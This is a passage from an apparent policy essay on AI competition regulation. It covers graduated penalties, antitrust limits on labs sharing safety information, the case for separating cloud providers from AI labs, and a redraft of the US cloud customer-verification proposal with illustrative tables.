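Flexibility also requires a range of penalties. If a law has only two penalties for five grades of offence, officials ignore minor breaches because both penalties seem excessive, and the worst offenders are punished too lightly. A regulator that can only block a model won't do so because a report is late. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a ladder that starts with persuasion and ends with removing a company's licence. They argue that a severe last step makes firms cooperate earlier, but it wasn't possible to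 tell from the Australian data whether agencies with such powers achieved more.

A lab that discovers a new way to defeat safeguards should warn other labs, but competition authorities understandably distrust rivals who exchange information. Between 1998 and 2002, the main makers of DRAM, a standard type of memory chip, fixed prices in a concentrated market where they shared a lot of information. Samsung paid a $300 million fine, and some of its executives went to prison. The OECD thinks collusion is less likely where technology moves fast and one firm leads. Frontier models are developing fast, but the lead changes hands often.

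A law can reduce the conflict by explicitly allowing competitors to share how an attack works, which safeguard failed and what fixed it, but not prices, spare capacity or release dates. Even a safety report can reveal that a new model is nearly ready, so the neutral body should remove names and dates before it passes reports on. This may be too slow during an attack, so security staff should be free to warn each other directly if they copy in the authority. An agreement to slow development should still need the government's approval.

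### Separating the layers by law

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, favour the stronger remedy of barring cloud providers from owning labs. This would make some of this drafting unnecessary, because a provider could no longer hurt a rival lab to win sales for its own. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, barred American railways from carrying goods from companies in which they held a stake.

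Narechania and Sitaraman favor separation mainly because it is easier to enforce than equal treatment. A regulator can easily find out whether a cloud owns a lab. Finding out whether it treats fifty labs equally means auditing its conduct or waiting for complaints from customers who depend on it and may be afraid to complain. They would combine separation with equal-access rules, because an independent cloud could still choose its customers or charge some of them prohibitive prices. They also accept that chips and clouds might work better together, in which case the separation would be between clouds and models.

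The first objection is lost efficiency. In the earlier example, the price falls and Lab A sells more when the cloud that owns it supplies computing power at cost. The table compares the possible outcomes, with customers' gain measured against the most they would have paid.

| Arrangement | Price | Customers gain | Lab B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud owns Lab A and serves Lab B | 56.7 | 939 | 278 |
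| Cloud and both labs are independent | 60 | 800 | 400 |
| Cloud owns Lab A and shuts Lab B out | 65 | 613 | 0 |

On these numbers, separation benefits customers only if there is more than about a 43% chance that the cloud would otherwise shut Lab B out. The last row assumes that no other cloud will serve Lab B, which is unrealistic while several large ones compete.

Separation could also slow safety work. If one company runs both the model and the servers, staff who notice a thief copying the model's weights can call colleagues to shut down the servers. Two companies need an agreed procedure and staff on call at both. But Anthropic and its cloud suppliers are already separate companies, so they must manage this anyway.

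Lost investment is a more serious worry. Microsoft, Amazon and Google together put about $24 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, and a ban on ownership stakes would have blocked those investments in the form they took. The European electricity studies also found less investment after companies had to sell their grids. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that separated clouds would compete by improving their cloud services. They also propose a public cloud, which a lab could use if private clouds refused to serve it. But they warn that a government scheme that only bought computing power from the big three would entrench those companies.

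The case for separating clouds and labs is therefore weak as long as a lab can move between several clouds. Separation is still useful as a last-resort penalty, much as the threat of a break-up helped Ofcom win commitments from BT in 2005.

### A cloud customer check, drafted twice

The January 2024 US proposal on infrastructure as a service (IaaS), or rented computing power, is a good starting point for a redraft because many firms said what they wanted changed. Providers would have had to verify foreign customers, certify their checks every year and be responsible for their foreign resellers, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, compares the checks to those in finance. The Commerce Department could have exempted a provider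 that had an approved programme for deterring abuse, according to JD Supra's *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules*. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, listed the proposal as not enacted.

*BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman) reports that the Commerce Department received nearly 500 comments. Microsoft, which had called for customer checks a year earlier, wanted to remove "burdensome and ineffective" data collection (Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). BSA asked for better exceptions for companies with abuse programmes. The i2Coalition, a trade group, asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about their models (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). The US-China Business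 Council objected that the exemption was vague and the department could revoke it at any time.

Most of these requests would have lowered the cost of complying with the duty without making it harder on competitors. The exemption is most likely to favour a large cloud provider, which can build an elaborate programme more easily than a small one. The middle column below is an invented example of what a cloud provider that owned a lab might want, and no company proposed it.

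| Subject | Self-interested draft | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check | Every provider, from its first foreign customer | Providers that rent one customer more than a set amount of computing power, counting linked data centres together |
| Method | The methods that leading providers use | Any method that passes a published accuracy test, including a free public service |
| Whom to refuse | Anyone the provider believes may be unsafe | Customers on an official list and those who can't prove who they are |
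| The provider's own lab | Doesn't count as a customer | Uses the same forms, queue and fees |
| What the customer reveals | Its plans, data and test results, to the provider | Its identity to the provider, and anything about the model to the regulator |
| Emergencies | The provider may suspend service whenever it sees a risk | The provider may suspend service for 72 hours on evidence of an attack, and must tell the regulator at once |
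| Appeals | Nobody may sue a provider that acted in good faith | The provider gives written reasons in two days, the regulator decides in ten, and a provider without grounds pays the customer's losses |
| Exemption | For providers with an approved abuse programme | The same, with published criteria and notice before withdrawal, but never from the rows on refusals, appeals and the provider's own lab |
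| Review | None | After two years, with the size threshold updated yearly |

Suppose Lab B asks to rent 5,000 accelerators from the cloud that owns Lab A. Under the self-interested draft, Lab B has to fill in a form describing its next model, though Lab A does not, and the cloud learns roughly when Lab B's model will appear. The cloud takes six weeks to consider the request and then refuses on safety grounds. If each lab leads the market for 120 days at a time, Lab B has lost about a third of its turn in the lead.

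Under the redraft, Lab B sends its plans to the regulator, and the cloud provider sees only a confirmation that they arrived. If the provider refuses, it must name a ground from the public list, and Lab B gets a decision within ten days. The provider could gain less, and it may have to pay for Lab B's losses.

The regulator should also publish how often each provider refuses labs that compete with its own. If a cloud turned away 8 of 40 competing labs and 10 of 1,000 other customers, the rates would be 20% and 1%. The gap wouldn't prove foreclosure, because labs train large models and are more likely to fail a check for good reasons. But officials and public-interest groups could use it to decide which refusals to examine first.

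The redraft weakens safety in some cases. If a customer with valid papers splits a suspicious training run among a dozen accounts, a cloud engineer may notice before any official does. But without evidence of an attack, the cloud provider can only report it and wait. The regulator would need staff on duty at night and at weekends, with the power to order a suspension immediately.

A cloud could also avoid the safety rules by telling Lab B that it has no spare machines, which will often be true during a shortage. Checking the claim would require a published waiting list and a rule about who comes first, which would mean regulating clouds as utilities.
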